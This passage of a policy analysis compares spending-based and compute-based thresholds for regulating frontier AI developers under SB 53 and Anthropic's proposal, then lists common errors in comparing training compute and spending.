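Spending tests apply to the whole developer, so a company can't avoid them by splitting its work into many small runs or distilling a large model. They also count experiments and staff, which a compute total leaves out. But they don't identify which model is dangerous, and a company's total can rise because of higher rents or generous pay. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a quarter of the $1 billion threshold Anthropic proposed on a year of research computing. They would be exempt, however capable their models became, unless their AI revenue exceeded $500 million. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose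 catastrophic risks in the future.

A low compute threshold works best for deciding which models to test. The results can then determine the developer's duties, while a spending or revenue threshold exempts small firms from some paperwork. A small firm should lose that exemption if its model proves dangerous, but neither the state laws nor Anthropic's June proposal provides for this.

### A checklist of common errors

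- Comparing one company's final run with another's whole budget.
- Treating contracts for future computing as money already spent on training.
- Counting the same data centre twice, as construction for its owner and as rent for its tenant.
- Crediting this quarter's spending to models whose training the developer paid for earlier.
- Applying a slope that already includes better methods to effective compute.
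- Using the rate at which followers catch up to forecast how fast the best model will improve.
- Taking a straight line as proof that an input drives progress, when the release date fits just as well.
- Testing money against compute with figures that someone calculated from one another.
- Comparing two companies' losses when they used different text and tokenizers.
- Assuming that a model below a legal compute threshold must be weak.
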